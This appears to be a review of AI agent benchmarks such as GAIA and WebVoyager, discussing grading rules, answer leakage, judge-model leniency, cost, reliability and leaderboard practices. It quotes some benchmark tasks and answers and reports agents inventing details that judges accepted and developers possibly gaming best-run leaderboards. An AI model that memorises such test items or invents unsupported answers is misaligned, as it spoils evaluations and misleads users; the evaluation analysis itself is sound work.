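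Such lucky passes are probably much less common than on multiple-choice tests, where a random guess often succeeds. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* credits GAIA with specifying its answer format and making answers hard to guess. Some researchers also relax the matching rule. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* adds a language model that can accept an answer with the same meaning as the reference, so "St. Petersburg" could be marked correct. Scores under this rule may be fairer, but they are not strictly comparable with official ones.

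### What a pass or fail leaves out

GAIA grades only the final answer. Mialon and colleagues considered grading the reasoning as well, but many routes can lead to the same answer and they saw no simple way to score them. Developers can optionally submit a record of their system's steps to the official leaderboard.

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) uses 117 records of GAIA runs by a team in which a manager agent delegates to a search agent. Experts had marked 570 errors in these records, nearly five per run, and rated 270 of them as high-impact. GAIA grades each run only as pass or fail, so a developer cannot tell from the grade whether the manager made a bad plan, the search agent misread a page, or both made errors that they later corrected.

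The grade also does not depend on where an agent found its answer, which matters because the validation answers are public and agents can search the web. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of a commercial agent, searched the records of 803 runs for the addresses of pages known to contain GAIA material. It found them in 25 runs, covering 12 questions. Nearly all were in search results rather than among the pages the agent opened, so there is little sign that it copied answers. Copying all 12 answers would have raised its score on the 165 questions by at most about seven points. But a search for known addresses cannot find every copy or show whether a model saw the answers in training.

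GAIA gives no credit for partial progress. An agent that identifies White but gives the wrong number of minutes scores zero, as does one that never opens the photograph. An agent that admits it cannot find the answer scores the same zero as one that confidently invents an answer, though the admission is much more useful to someone relying on the result.

GAIA's grade also leaves out cost. On the *GAIA Benchmark* page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a scaffold running Claude Opus 4 solved 107 of the 165 questions for $666. The same scaffold running the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 106 for $122. The Opus 4 run cost more than five times as much for one extra correct answer, a difference well within chance.

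GAIA also leaves the choice of tools to whoever runs the test. *Establishing Best Practices* marks it down for not specifying versions of tools and websites, and for lacking a standard harness to handle errors such as a search service refusing further requests. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% in one scaffold and 35.8% in another with the same reasoning setting.

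### The first scores

The original experiments compared people, a search engine and several systems built on GPT-4:

| Who or what answered | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, running on GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, without tools | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4, without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
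| First page of web search results | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |

Overall, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. The annotators took an average of 6.8 minutes at Level 1 and 17.7 minutes at Level 3. The search engine's low score supports the claim that most answers were not available in plain text online when the benchmark appeared.

The human score of 92% is probably higher than the annotators would have achieved on an independently checked set of questions, though they do seem to have found the questions manageable. The score comes from the annotators who checked the draft questions, and it includes only their answers to questions that the researchers judged valid. A question counted as valid only if at least one of its two checkers agreed with its author. This rule rightly excluded many ambiguous questions, but it would also have excluded a fair question that both checkers got wrong.

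GPT-4 also had help from the researchers, who chose plugins by hand for each question. These add-ons let ChatGPT use outside services. The researchers called the result an estimate of GPT-4's potential, and nobody could reproduce it exactly because plugins kept changing or disappearing. AutoGPT, an early agent that selected its own tools, did far worse. At Level 2 it scored below GPT-4 without tools, so giving a model tools did not guarantee that it could use them well.

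These scores are now out of date. By June 2026, a system on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* had scored 93.4% on the test set, slightly above the original human score.

### How close the questions come to a developer's work

GAIA contains little software engineering. The annotators listed coding as a requirement for 154 questions, but this category includes calculators and tools for reversing words or encoding messages. Only one of the 109 attached files is a Python program. Every answer is a number, a few words or a short list, so none can be a code patch. Agents also don't have to change anything on a website, such as by posting a comment or booking a meeting. The later benchmark Gaia2 does include actions such as adding events to a calendar.

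GAIA most resembles the parts of a developer's job that involve looking things up and reading documents. Before fixing the calendar program's export bug, for example, a developer might need to find out how the standard for calendar files treats events with no end time. A developer might also need to find the release in which a library dropped a setting, or check a total in a spreadsheet sent by a customer. A high GAIA score is reasonable evidence that an agent can help with such tasks when the material is public and in English, the language of all the questions.

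Developers' questions are usually less precise than GAIA's, which often specify the source, date and rounding so that only one answer is correct. Mialon and colleagues acknowledged that this makes some of GAIA's questions sound unnatural. A developer would more likely ask, "Can an event have no end time?" A good reply would explain that the answer depends on the file format and link to the relevant part of the standard, but GAIA's grading rule could not give credit for the explanation or the link.

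## WebVoyager: tasks on live websites, 2024

Unlike GAIA, which lets an agent look for an answer anywhere on the web, WebVoyager starts the agent on a particular website and tests whether it can use that site's search boxes, filters and calendars. Hongliang He and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, published WebVoyager in January 2024. The name refers to both an agent that browses by looking at screenshots and the 643-task benchmark they built to test it. Later developers mostly run the benchmark with their own agents.

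### How the agent reads and uses a page

Many earlier web agents read a page's HTML, the code behind it, which is long and does not show how the page looks. WebVoyager gives its agent screenshots instead. A small program finds the links, buttons and text boxes on the page and draws a numbered border around each. The model, a version of GPT-4 that can read images (GPT-4V), receives the marked screenshot and the text of the numbered elements. It can then choose a button by its number without working out its exact position on the screen.

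At each step the model writes a short thought and chooses one of seven actions: click, type, scroll, wait, go back, jump to Google Search, or answer. The scaffold carries out the action in a real browser and returns a new screenshot. It keeps all earlier thoughts and actions in the model's context but only the three latest screenshots.

One task asks for a simpler form of x^5 − 20x^4 + 163x^3 − 676x^2 + 1424x − 1209, using the calculation website Wolfram Alpha. The agent needed three steps:

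1. It typed the polynomial into element 8, the input box, and the scaffold pressed Enter.
2. It looked at the screenshot of the results and scrolled down.
3. It answered (x − 4)^5 + 3(x − 4)^3 + 7.

Multiplying out the brackets confirms that the answer is correct. Other sites are harder to operate. When a task asked for the cheapest one-way flight from New York to London on 22 January, the agent clicked on 22 December, tried to correct the date and failed. Calendars are difficult for this design because they are full of numbers, which the model sometimes confused with the labels.

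### Live, saved and simulated sites

The 2023 benchmark Mind2Web avoids the live web by using saved copies of pages, and it compares each of the agent's actions with a recorded route through them. Saved pages never change, but an agent that takes a different route, even a good one, soon reaches a page that nobody saved.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built their own working websites for *WebArena*: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a system for managing an online store. They filled these with data from real sites and wrote 812 tasks. Because they control the sites, they can reset them to the same state before each run, and a program can check whether an agent placed an order or changed a file. Agents can also post messages and delete reviews without affecting anyone. In the original tests, people completed 78.24% of the tasks and the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41%.

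Simulated sites lack some of the difficulties of real ones. *Agent-E* (2024), which describes a web agent, gives their simpler page structure as a reason for testing on WebVoyager instead. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, add that real sites have elaborate date pickers, pop-ups and content embedded from elsewhere. In *WebVoyager*, He and colleagues wanted agents to cope with such features, as well as advertisements and constant updates. Using live sites meant giving up control of the test, since they could not reset Amazon or inspect its database. They also left out sites that required a login. *WebForge* (2026) describes a three-way trade-off between realism, reproducibility and ease of scaling up, and argues that no existing benchmark achieves all three.

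WebVoyager covers only a small part of the live web. Skyvern, a company that makes a web agent, points out that the benchmark's 15 sites were hand-picked from millions. Zunic argues in *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent* that the tasks mainly test planning and leave out the most technically awkward pages. An agent that does well on WebVoyager may therefore still fail on other sites, such as a company's old internal booking system.

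### What the tasks ask

WebVoyager's 15 sites include Amazon, Booking.com, Google Flights, BBC News, GitHub and Allrecipes. Hongliang He and colleagues first rewrote some Mind2Web tasks for five of the sites. They gave these to GPT-4 Turbo as examples, had it write about 100 more, and corrected the results by hand. They then generated the remaining tasks using examples from the growing pool, and checked that there were no duplicates and that each answer could be found on the site. Every site has at least 40 tasks.

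Most tasks involve looking something up. In one, the agent has to find a vegetarian lasagne recipe with courgettes and at least four stars, and in another, the most popular GitHub project on visualising climate data. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a later agent, lists the task types as information retrieval, comparison and navigation. The project's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, include a sample prompt for generating more tasks, with directions to avoid complicated page operations, videos and long searches through old material.

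In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) found the same emphasis across WebVoyager and three other web benchmarks. They used a model to label the interactions that 15,700 tasks required. Searching, filtering and extracting information dominated. Only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging, and none involved uploading a file or editing a spreadsheet cell.

Akkil and colleagues checked all 643 tasks and estimated that about 15% ask for well-known facts, such as the men's 100-metre world record. A model may be able to answer these from its training or with one search.

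WebVoyager's GitHub tasks resemble a developer's search for a library to use. They do not cover work inside the developer's own account, because the benchmark excludes logins. WebArena comes closer to that work, with tasks such as finding the merge requests (another name for pull requests) assigned to the user.

### Grading by people and by a judge model

GAIA's method of matching a stored answer would not work for most of these tasks. WebVoyager lists all the acceptable answers for only 22.3% of them. The others were open-ended, had too many correct answers to list, or depended on changing information such as flight prices.

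WebVoyager relied mainly on people to evaluate agents. They looked at every screenshot and action in a run and decided whether the agent had completed the task. For 300 tasks, three people judged each run separately and then resolved any disagreements.

He et al. also tested GPT-4V as a judge. It received the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots, and returned an explanation followed by "SUCCESS" or "NOT SUCCESS". Its instructions were to fail an agent that completed only part of a task, to go by the screenshot if the answer contradicted it, and to accept anything in the answer that no screenshot showed. The last rule makes sense when the evidence was on an earlier page, but it could also let an invented detail pass.

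The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the settled human verdicts on the 300 tasks:

| Screenshots given to the judge | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last two | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last three | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 85.3% | 0.70 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

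κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

With all the screenshots, p_o is 0.853 and κ is 0.70, which implies that chance alone would produce about 51% agreement. The three people agreed to a similar degree before their discussion, scoring 0.7 on a related measure for more than two raters. He et al. concluded that GPT-4V could be a reliable judge.

The judge still disagreed with people on about 44 of the 300 tasks (85.3% agreement). Its mistakes largely cancelled out over the whole benchmark, where it passed 57.1% of the agent's runs and people passed 59.1%, but the gaps were larger on some individual sites. On Coursera, an online-course site, the judge passed 57.9% of runs and people passed 73.8%, while on Hugging Face the judge passed 55.8% and people passed 44.2%. Later audits found more disagreement between judge models and people.

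The choice of judge also affects the score. As judge, GPT-4o passed 63.0% of the original agent's runs, about six points more than GPT-4V did. When the agent also ran on GPT-4o, the GPT-4o judge passed 64.1% of its runs and the GPT-4V judge passed 55.5%. OpenAI has since retired the original judge model, and many later developers use GPT-4o, so part of the rise in scores since 2024 may come from a more lenient judge.

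### The first scores

Human graders judged that the original agent completed 59.1% of the tasks. A version that read a text description of each page completed 40.1%. GPT-4 (All Tools), an OpenAI product that could browse the web and run code, completed 30.8%. It relied on Bing search and could not open some of the sites directly.

Screenshots helped most on sites with calendars and other visual controls. On Booking.com, the version with screenshots completed 43.2% of the tasks and the text version completed 2.3%. On Google Flights, the figures were 59.5% and 7.1%. The two versions performed about equally on text-heavy sites such as GitHub and Cambridge Dictionary.

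He et al. also examined the failures in a sample of 300 tasks. In 44.4% of the failures, the agent got stuck and ran out of steps, often because it kept scrolling or repeated a poor search. In 24.8% it misread the page or chose the wrong element, and in 21.8% it gave a plausible but wrong answer. For example, when a task asked for the cheapest product, it might report a cheap one already on the screen without sorting the list. In most of the remaining 9.0%, it failed to follow its instructions, for instance by stopping early.

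These scores are now out of date. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of agent, with numbered screenshots and no orchestrator, on newer models. The agent scored 65.1% with GPT-4o, 79.3% with OpenAI's o3 and 90.6% with GPT-5. A better model alone therefore raised a single agent's score by 25 points. The comparison with the original 59.1% is less direct, because Awadallah and colleagues allowed 100 steps instead of 15 and changed some of the tasks. A leaderboard kept by the browser company Steel.dev lists scores as high as 99.19%.

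### Why live tasks age

Expired dates are the most predictable problem. One task is to find a hotel in Bali for 1 to 4 January 2024, which can no longer be booked. Akkil and colleagues counted more than 75 tasks with fixed dates. Users are supposed to update these dates by hand, but the project's instructions don't specify how far to move them. A date six months ahead may require more clicks through a calendar than one next week, so the update can change a task's difficulty.

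Websites also change their content. One question asks when Apple's Vision Pro headset will be released, but it has been on sale since 2024. A stored answer can become wrong while the task still works. *WebFovea* (2026) reports that for 13 of 100 tasks from another live benchmark, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition. The researchers could not reach the sites for another 16.

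The result can depend on where and when the agent runs. A request for locksmiths that are "open now" has different answers at noon and midnight, and the sports site ESPN shows different menus in different countries.

Finally, many sites try to block automated visitors, for instance with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. *WebVoyager* (2024) left out sites that used CAPTCHAs, but some of its 15 sites have since added such checks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that 93% of their 86 attempts on Cambridge Dictionary ended with the agent reporting a security check. The rate was at most 2.4% on each of the other 14 sites. Blocking also depends on the browser's settings. *RMSWeb* (2026), a paper on a method for training web agents, reports that the checks appeared when the browser identified itself as desktop Chrome, so the researchers ran the dictionary tasks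 without that setting. *TimeWarp* (2026) predicts that sites will become stricter. A blocked visit is weak evidence about an agent's ability to plan or read a page, though it matters to anyone who wants the task done.

### One name, several task sets

According to Akkil and colleagues, the benchmark's creators have not actively maintained it. Developers have had to decide for themselves which tasks to repair or remove:

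| Source | Tasks | Changes to the tasks | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 643 | None | People; GPT-4V as a second measure |
| Skyvern | 635 | Removed 8; updated old travel dates and answers | Automatic |
| Awadallah and colleagues | About 595 | Removed about 48; changed dates in about 50 | GPT-4o |
| *Surfer 2* | 590 | Moved Google-dependent tasks to Bing | Majority of three GPT-4o verdicts, last 5 screenshots |
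| Zunic | 588 | Removed 55; moved dates by a year | A model, with some verdicts corrected by hand |
| *RMSWeb* | 588 | Removed 55; updated dates | GPT-4o, last 4 screenshots |
| Pham-Dinh and colleagues | 536 | Removed 107; moved dates in 64 by three years | GPT-4o, last 15 screenshots |

Removing the Vision Pro question is reasonable, but other decisions are more debatable. Akkil and colleagues say that many of the 55 tasks Zunic removed were difficult rather than impossible. They also found that Skyvern had made some tasks easier, for example by lowering the required rating for a chocolate chip cookie recipe from five stars to 4.5.

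Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed 107 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks. This change alone raised the score of one of their agents from 60.3% to 69.2%.

Removing tasks could even reverse a ranking. Zunic reported 89.1% and Skyvern 85.85%. If every removed task counted as a failure, their scores out of 643 would be about 81% and 85%, putting Skyvern ahead. That would penalize both agents unfairly, since some of those tasks really were impossible, but the published gap is too small to establish which agent was better.

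Some comparisons are even less rigorous. *WebSight* (2025) reports a 68% success rate on a subset of 50 tasks and lists it beside other agents' scores on several hundred tasks. With only 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about ±13 percentage points.

Akkil and colleagues tried to repair the benchmark with a new set of 535 tasks. Each task names the website that the agent must use, and a script sets travel dates a fixed number of days ahead. They also replaced ambiguous wording, for example by telling the agent to "find" a hotel rather than "book" it. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) introduces another live-web benchmark and describes how it will be maintained. Its creators plan to check vulnerable tasks by hand, publish any changes as a new version and archive the old one, so that readers can tell which tasks an older score refers to.

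## Agent teams on the three benchmarks, 2024–2026

The best score on GAIA's leaderboard rose from about 41% of test questions answered correctly in October 2024 to 93% by June 2026. Most of the leading systems used several agents, several models or both, and some of their developers credited their scores to the team design. Models and tools also improved during this period, and the published results rarely separate their effects from those of the team design.

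### Magentic-One, a team with fixed roles

Microsoft's Magentic-One, released in November 2024, has an orchestrator and four members: WebSurfer, FileSurfer, a Coder and a terminal. Fourney and colleagues gave each member a tool rather than a job title such as "researcher" or "analyst", because a researcher and an analyst may both need a browser. This division also leaves fewer choices at each step. The orchestrator picks one of the four members, and WebSurfer, for instance, then decides whether to click, type or scroll.

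The orchestrator keeps a record of progress and a list of facts. The list separates facts given in the question from those that must be looked up or worked out. The team may depart from the orchestrator's plan. If time runs out, the orchestrator submits its best guess, since GAIA does not penalize guesses.

Fourney and colleagues illustrate the process with a GAIA question that includes a picture of a Python script. When run on a list of strings, the script produces a web address, and the page at that address contains a second program, written in C++. The team has to run the second program and return the sum of the third and fifth integers. It takes seven steps:

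1. FileSurfer opens the picture and extracts the Python code.
2. The Coder analyses the code.
3. The terminal runs it and returns the web address.
4. WebSurfer opens the address and extracts the C++ code.
5. The Coder analyses the C++ code.
6. The terminal runs it.
7. The orchestrator decides that the task is complete and reports the result.

Each step needs the result of the one before, so the agents work one at a time and dividing the work among them saves no time. Some handover errors are also easier to notice than others. If FileSurfer misreads a character in the picture, the web address will probably not work, and the orchestrator can send FileSurfer back to look again. But the C++ program may still run and return a plausible wrong answer if WebSurfer miscopies a number in the code.

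Magentic-One scored 32.3% on GAIA's test set when all its agents used GPT-4o. Fourney and colleagues then switched the orchestrator's planning and the Coder to o1-preview, an OpenAI model built for reasoning, and the score rose to 38.0%. The leaderboard's top entry, omne, scored 40.5%. Each score had a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the difference between omne and the o1-preview version of Magentic-One was not statistically significant.

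On GAIA, the o1-preview version of Fourney and colleagues' agent team was one point ahead of omne at Level 1 and about four points behind at Levels 2 and 3. These results do not support their suggestion that the team competed better on hard tasks than on easy ones. They proposed that coordination may add a fixed overhead that is worthwhile only in long tasks.

Fourney and colleagues also tested what each part of the team contributed. On the validation questions, replacing the orchestrator with a simpler one that kept no records and made no plan lowered performance by 31%. Removing any one of the other agents lowered it by 21% to 39%, with the largest drop when FileSurfer was removed. The records and tools were clearly useful, but removing FileSurfer also removes the team's usual way of opening files, so the test cannot show whether the tools had to belong to separate agents. Answering that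 would require comparing the team with a single agent that had all the same tools, which they left to future research.

Magentic-One was not run on SWE-bench or WebVoyager. Its Coder agent wrote a complete new program every time it corrected a mistake, which is impractical in a project with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The agent team was also slow and expensive, taking tens of minutes and perhaps several dollars per task.

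### Aime, a team that creates its members

According to Fourney and colleagues, a fixed team may include agents that distract the orchestrator because the task does not need them, and it may lack skills that the task requires. *Aime* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-agent system from the Chinese technology company ByteDance that creates its agents during the task.

Aime's planner keeps a checklist of subtasks. In each round it produces an updated checklist and one next action:

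(L_{t+1}, g_{t+1}) = planner(G, L_t, H_t)

G is the goal, L_t the current checklist and H_t the history of results. The next action, g_{t+1}, is usually a subtask to delegate. A component called the actor factory then builds an agent for that subtask. It selects ready-made bundles of tools, such as one for web search and one for file handling, and writes instructions that include a role, background knowledge and the required output format. For a bug report, it might create one agent to read the code and then another to find the fault. Each agent can update the checklist as it works, and ends with a report giving the outcome, a summary and the location of any files it made.

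Shi and colleagues present Aime as an improvement on teams that make one plan and follow it to the end. Magentic-One could already revise its plan, so Aime differs from it mainly by creating agents on demand.

Aime is unusual because its developers reported scores on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Aime | Systems it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 77.6% | Langfun 71.5%, Trase 70.3%, OWL 69.1% |
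| SWE-bench Verified | 66.4% | OpenHands 65.8%, SWE-agent 62.4% |
| WebVoyager | 92.3% | Browser Use 89.1%, Operator 87%, Skyvern 85.6% |

Shi and colleagues write that all the systems used the same model "where applicable", but they do not name it. This cannot have been true of every system in the table, because Operator is an OpenAI product that runs on OpenAI's own model. Browser Use's score of 89.1% matches the one Zunic had already published, and Skyvern's is within 0.3 points of its developer's figure, so Shi and colleagues probably copied both. Those two developers had also removed different tasks from WebVoyager before testing, and later audits raised further doubts about web scores.

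Shi and colleagues say they used GAIA's "public test set", but the answers to that set are private. Their score of 77.6% matches 128 correct answers out of the 165 validation questions, but no whole number out of the 300 or 301 test questions, so they most likely used the validation set.

Aime's leads are also small. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 332 tasks and OpenHands solved 329. A three-task difference is too small to be statistically significant, even if both systems had used the same model. On GAIA, Aime's ten-question lead over Langfun would be significant only if the two systems' results differed on no more than 20 questions, and the totals are not enough to determine how many there were.

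Shi and colleagues attribute the GAIA score to the planner and the SWE-bench score to the actor factory, but they did not test the system with either component removed. Their results show that one team design can do well on three very different benchmarks, but are weak evidence that creating agents on demand was the reason.

### OpenHands-Versa, one agent with general tools

A month before Aime appeared, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, asked how far a single agent could get with a few general tools. They started with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that could already edit files, run code and read web pages as text. They added screenshots with marked buttons, a search service, and software that converts PDFs, slides and other files to text. Every ten steps, the scaffold prompted the agent to summarise its progress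 and plan its next steps, so the agent did part of an orchestrator's job itself.

OpenHands-Versa, a single agent, scored 51.2% on GAIA's test set using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The best openly documented team in the comparison, Open Deep Research, scored 49.8% using OpenAI's o1. The difference is four questions out of 301, and the models differ, so the single agent matched the team rather than beating it. Soni and colleagues excluded systems with no published code or technical details, some of which scored up to 77%.

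A comparison with the original OpenHands is more informative because both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The new tools and planning reminders together raised the GAIA score from 37.2% for the original to 51.2% for OpenHands-Versa, without adding any agents. On SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of JavaScript bug reports that often include images, both versions scored about 31%.

Changing only the search service raised OpenHands-Versa's score on GAIA's validation set from 57.0% with Brave to 58.2% with Exa and 64.2% with Tavily. Brave returned extracts from web pages, while Exa and Tavily returned summaries written by a language model. Tavily also supplied a direct answer to each query. The seven-point gap between Brave and Tavily is wider than Aime's lead over Langfun.

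Soni and colleagues also tested whether OWL, an agent team that did well on GAIA, could do other work. In OWL, one agent plans and gives instructions to another. It had scored 58.2% on GAIA's validation set, though Aime's developers listed it at 69.1%, probably for a different version. OWL's tools included searches of Wikipedia and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Both suit GAIA, which has many questions about facts on Wikipedia and some about pages that no longer exist.

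The new test, The Agent Company, simulates a software company with a code-hosting site, shared files, a project tracker and chat. In one task, the agent has to find a survey in the shared files and tell a simulated HR manager which three drinks are most popular. OWL completed 4.0% of the tasks, compared with 33.1% for OpenHands-Versa.

Much of that gap probably comes from the models. OWL ran on GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are older than Claude Sonnet 4. An earlier version of OpenHands completed 8.6% of the tasks with GPT-4o and 24.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so changing the model nearly tripled a single agent's score. The fairest available comparison is therefore between OWL's 4.0% and the earlier OpenHands' 8.6%. OWL also had no command line and could not edit existing files, which many tasks in a software company require. Its low score is good evidence that GAIA does not test these abilities,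 but not much evidence of how a team with suitable tools would have done.

### How GAIA's leaderboard filled up

OpenAI's Deep Research, launched in early 2025, scored 67.4% on GAIA with one attempt per question. According to Steel.dev, the score rose to 72.6% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. This five-point gain took about 64 times the computation but required no new model or team of agents.

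By April 2026, the top two entries on Steel.dev's list were tied at 92.4%. One of them, from Alibaba Cloud, combined models from six developers: Alibaba's Qwen, Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi. Such mixtures were common near the top, and Steel.dev warns that their scores usually cannot be attributed to any single model. The scores are just as hard to attribute to teamwork, because different models may know different facts and make different mistakes.

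In June 2026, a system from CustomGPT.ai took the lead with 93.4%. It was still at the top of Hugging Face's official leaderboard in late July. Its score was very close to the original human results at the two harder levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai, June 2026 | 97.9% | 91.8% | 87.8% |
| Human annotators, 2023 | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

The system used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, a math version of Qwen, and a small NVIDIA model designed to pass work to other models and tools. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were ten months old by then. NVIDIA's own entry using the small model had scored 90.4%. The improvement since then may have come from a better combination of models and tools, or partly from repeated submissions.

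Repeated submissions matter because the leaderboard shows the best run rather than an average. The leading entry is labelled version 22, and Steel.dev lists four versions of another system, JoinAI, whose scores rose from 86.7% to 90.7%. A developer who submits many versions will probably get a lucky run eventually, even if the later versions are no better. The June entry beat the April leaders by only three questions.

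Hugging Face has closed the leaderboard for the validation set because it was "no longer informative". The validation set's answers were public, so a high score could come from a system that had seen them. The test set does not have this weakness, but it leaves little room for better systems to improve the score. A system that scores 93.4% misses only about 20 of the 301 questions, and some of those may have faulty reference answers.

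An agent team is no longer necessary for a top score on SWE-bench Verified. Aime's team scored 66.4%, which was competitive in July 2025, but Claude Opus 5 has since solved nearly all the tasks as a single agent.

### The price of a correct answer

The top entry on GAIA's official leaderboard lists its models, scores and date, but not its cost. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) records accuracy and cost. For its 2025 paper, the project ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000 in total.

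One of the systems it tested is Open Deep Research, the team that OpenHands-Versa narrowly outscored. Its main agent writes code and reads files, and it hands web searches to a second agent. HAL's *HF Open Deep Research* page gives results for 15 model settings on GAIA's validation set, including these six:

| Model | Accuracy | Total cost | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 62.8% | $360 | $3.50 |
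| Claude Opus 4 | 57.6% | $1,686 | $17.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | $110 | $1.30 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 47.9% | $81 | $1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 28.5% | $1,307 | $27.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4% | $19 | $0.60 |

These models and prices date from 2025. The same team design scored from 19% to 63%, depending on its model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored half as much as the older Claude Opus 4, which may mean that the newer model worked badly with this scaffold.

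The cheapest correct answers are not necessarily the best value, because someone has to find out which answers are correct. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the team gave a wrong answer or none four times out of five. But the team was poor value with every model. For each of the 15 settings, HAL had another entry that was at least as accurate and no more expensive, and better on one of the two measures. With GPT-5, for example, Open Deep Research solved about 104 questions for $360, nearly three times what the scaffold running Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost to solve 106.

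### Repeated and reworded questions

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of GAIA's 165 validation questions, with each model working as a single agent in the same scaffold. They turned off random word choice wherever the model allowed it, but results still varied between runs, partly because of tiny differences in how servers carry out calculations.

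They measured consistency as the average over all questions of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A question that the agent always gets right or always gets wrong contributes 1. A question with four successes out of five contributes 0.36, and one with three successes contributes 0.04.

The project's results page, *Benchmark: GAIA*, lists the most accurate agent at 79.2% accuracy and 0.84 consistency. The consistency formula implies that the agent got mixed results on between 17% and 25% of the questions. If the accuracy figure is the average of the same five runs, the agent succeeded every time on only about 59% to 74% of the questions. Consistency is useful only alongside accuracy, because an agent can also score well by reliably failing. The least accurate agent, at 12.9%, was as consistent as the most accurate one for this reason.

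Users also could not rely on the most accurate agent to flag its own mistakes. After each question, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, it reported higher confidence in the correct one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability on GAIA had barely improved over two years of model releases, despite large gains in accuracy. They did not test teams. A team might be more reliable if its members check one another's work or vote on the answer, but it might also be less reliable, because one agent can invent a fact that all the others then assume is true.

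The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite each question in five ways that imitated hurried typing, with abbreviations, typos and missing words. One formal question, about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". The most accurate agent kept 88% of its original accuracy, which would take it from 79% to about 70%. Across all 15 agents, the share kept ranged from 66% to 100%.

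Rewording usually reduced accuracy more than tool failures did. When the researchers made a fifth of tool calls fail at first, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. Some of the loss from rewording may have come from GPT-4o dropping details about rounding or format, which could make a GAIA answer wrong. But developers also leave out details and mistype words, and GAIA's carefully edited questions don't expose agents to such errors.

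## Re-examining the web navigation scores, 2025–2026

In early 2025, the published WebVoyager scores for two web agents, Browser Use and OpenAI's Operator, were 89.1% and 87%. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi et al., 2025) tested both agents on a new set of tasks on live websites, with people judging every run. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Browser Use 30.0%.

Two agents that scored almost the same on WebVoyager were 31 points apart on other web tasks. Aime's lead of three to five points over them on WebVoyager is therefore very weak evidence that its team design helps.

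### Three faults in WebVoyager

Xue and colleagues criticised WebVoyager's narrow coverage, its easy shortcuts and its judge model. The benchmark has only 15 websites, and many of its tasks need little navigation.

The researchers built a simple agent to measure the shortcuts. It writes a Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer on that page, without using the site's menus, filters or search box. Human judges found that it completed 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. These passes are legitimate, since a person who wanted a film's release date might do the same, but they are not evidence that an agent can operate a website.

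The judge model's main weakness was that it accepted invented details in the agent's final answer. In one of the new tasks, Browser Use had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. It listed several cars, but one was in Wisconsin and another in California. When Xue and colleagues applied WebVoyager's judging method to runs from five agents, with GPT-4o as the judge, it agreed with people 73.9% of the time. WebVoyager had reported 85.3% agreement, using an earlier model as the judge and runs from its own agent.

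### Online-Mind2Web

The new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 websites. Xue and colleagues started with 650 tasks from the 2023 benchmark Mind2Web and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference routes. They kept 167 of the original tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a later live version and wrote 75 themselves. They left out ambiguous tasks and sites with strong bot protection.

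One task is to calculate the cost of sending a 3-pound package by FedEx, and another is to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax. A few are closer to a developer's work, such as finding the most-discussed open issue in a trending GitHub project. Difficulty is based on the number of steps a person needed: 83 tasks are easy (up to 5 steps), 143 are medium (6 to 10) and 74 are hard (11 or more). In a 100-task sample, the simple search agent solved 22% of the tasks overall, about half of the easy ones but only 3% of the hard ones.

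Xue and colleagues tested six agents. Each started on the relevant website with an instruction not to use Google. At least two people judged each run, and a third settled any disagreement. Three of the agents had published WebVoyager scores that allow a direct comparison:

| Agent | WebVoyager, as published | Online-Mind2Web, judged by people | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 87% | 61.3% | 26 points |
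| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% | 45 points |
| Browser Use | 89.1% | 30.0% | 59 points |

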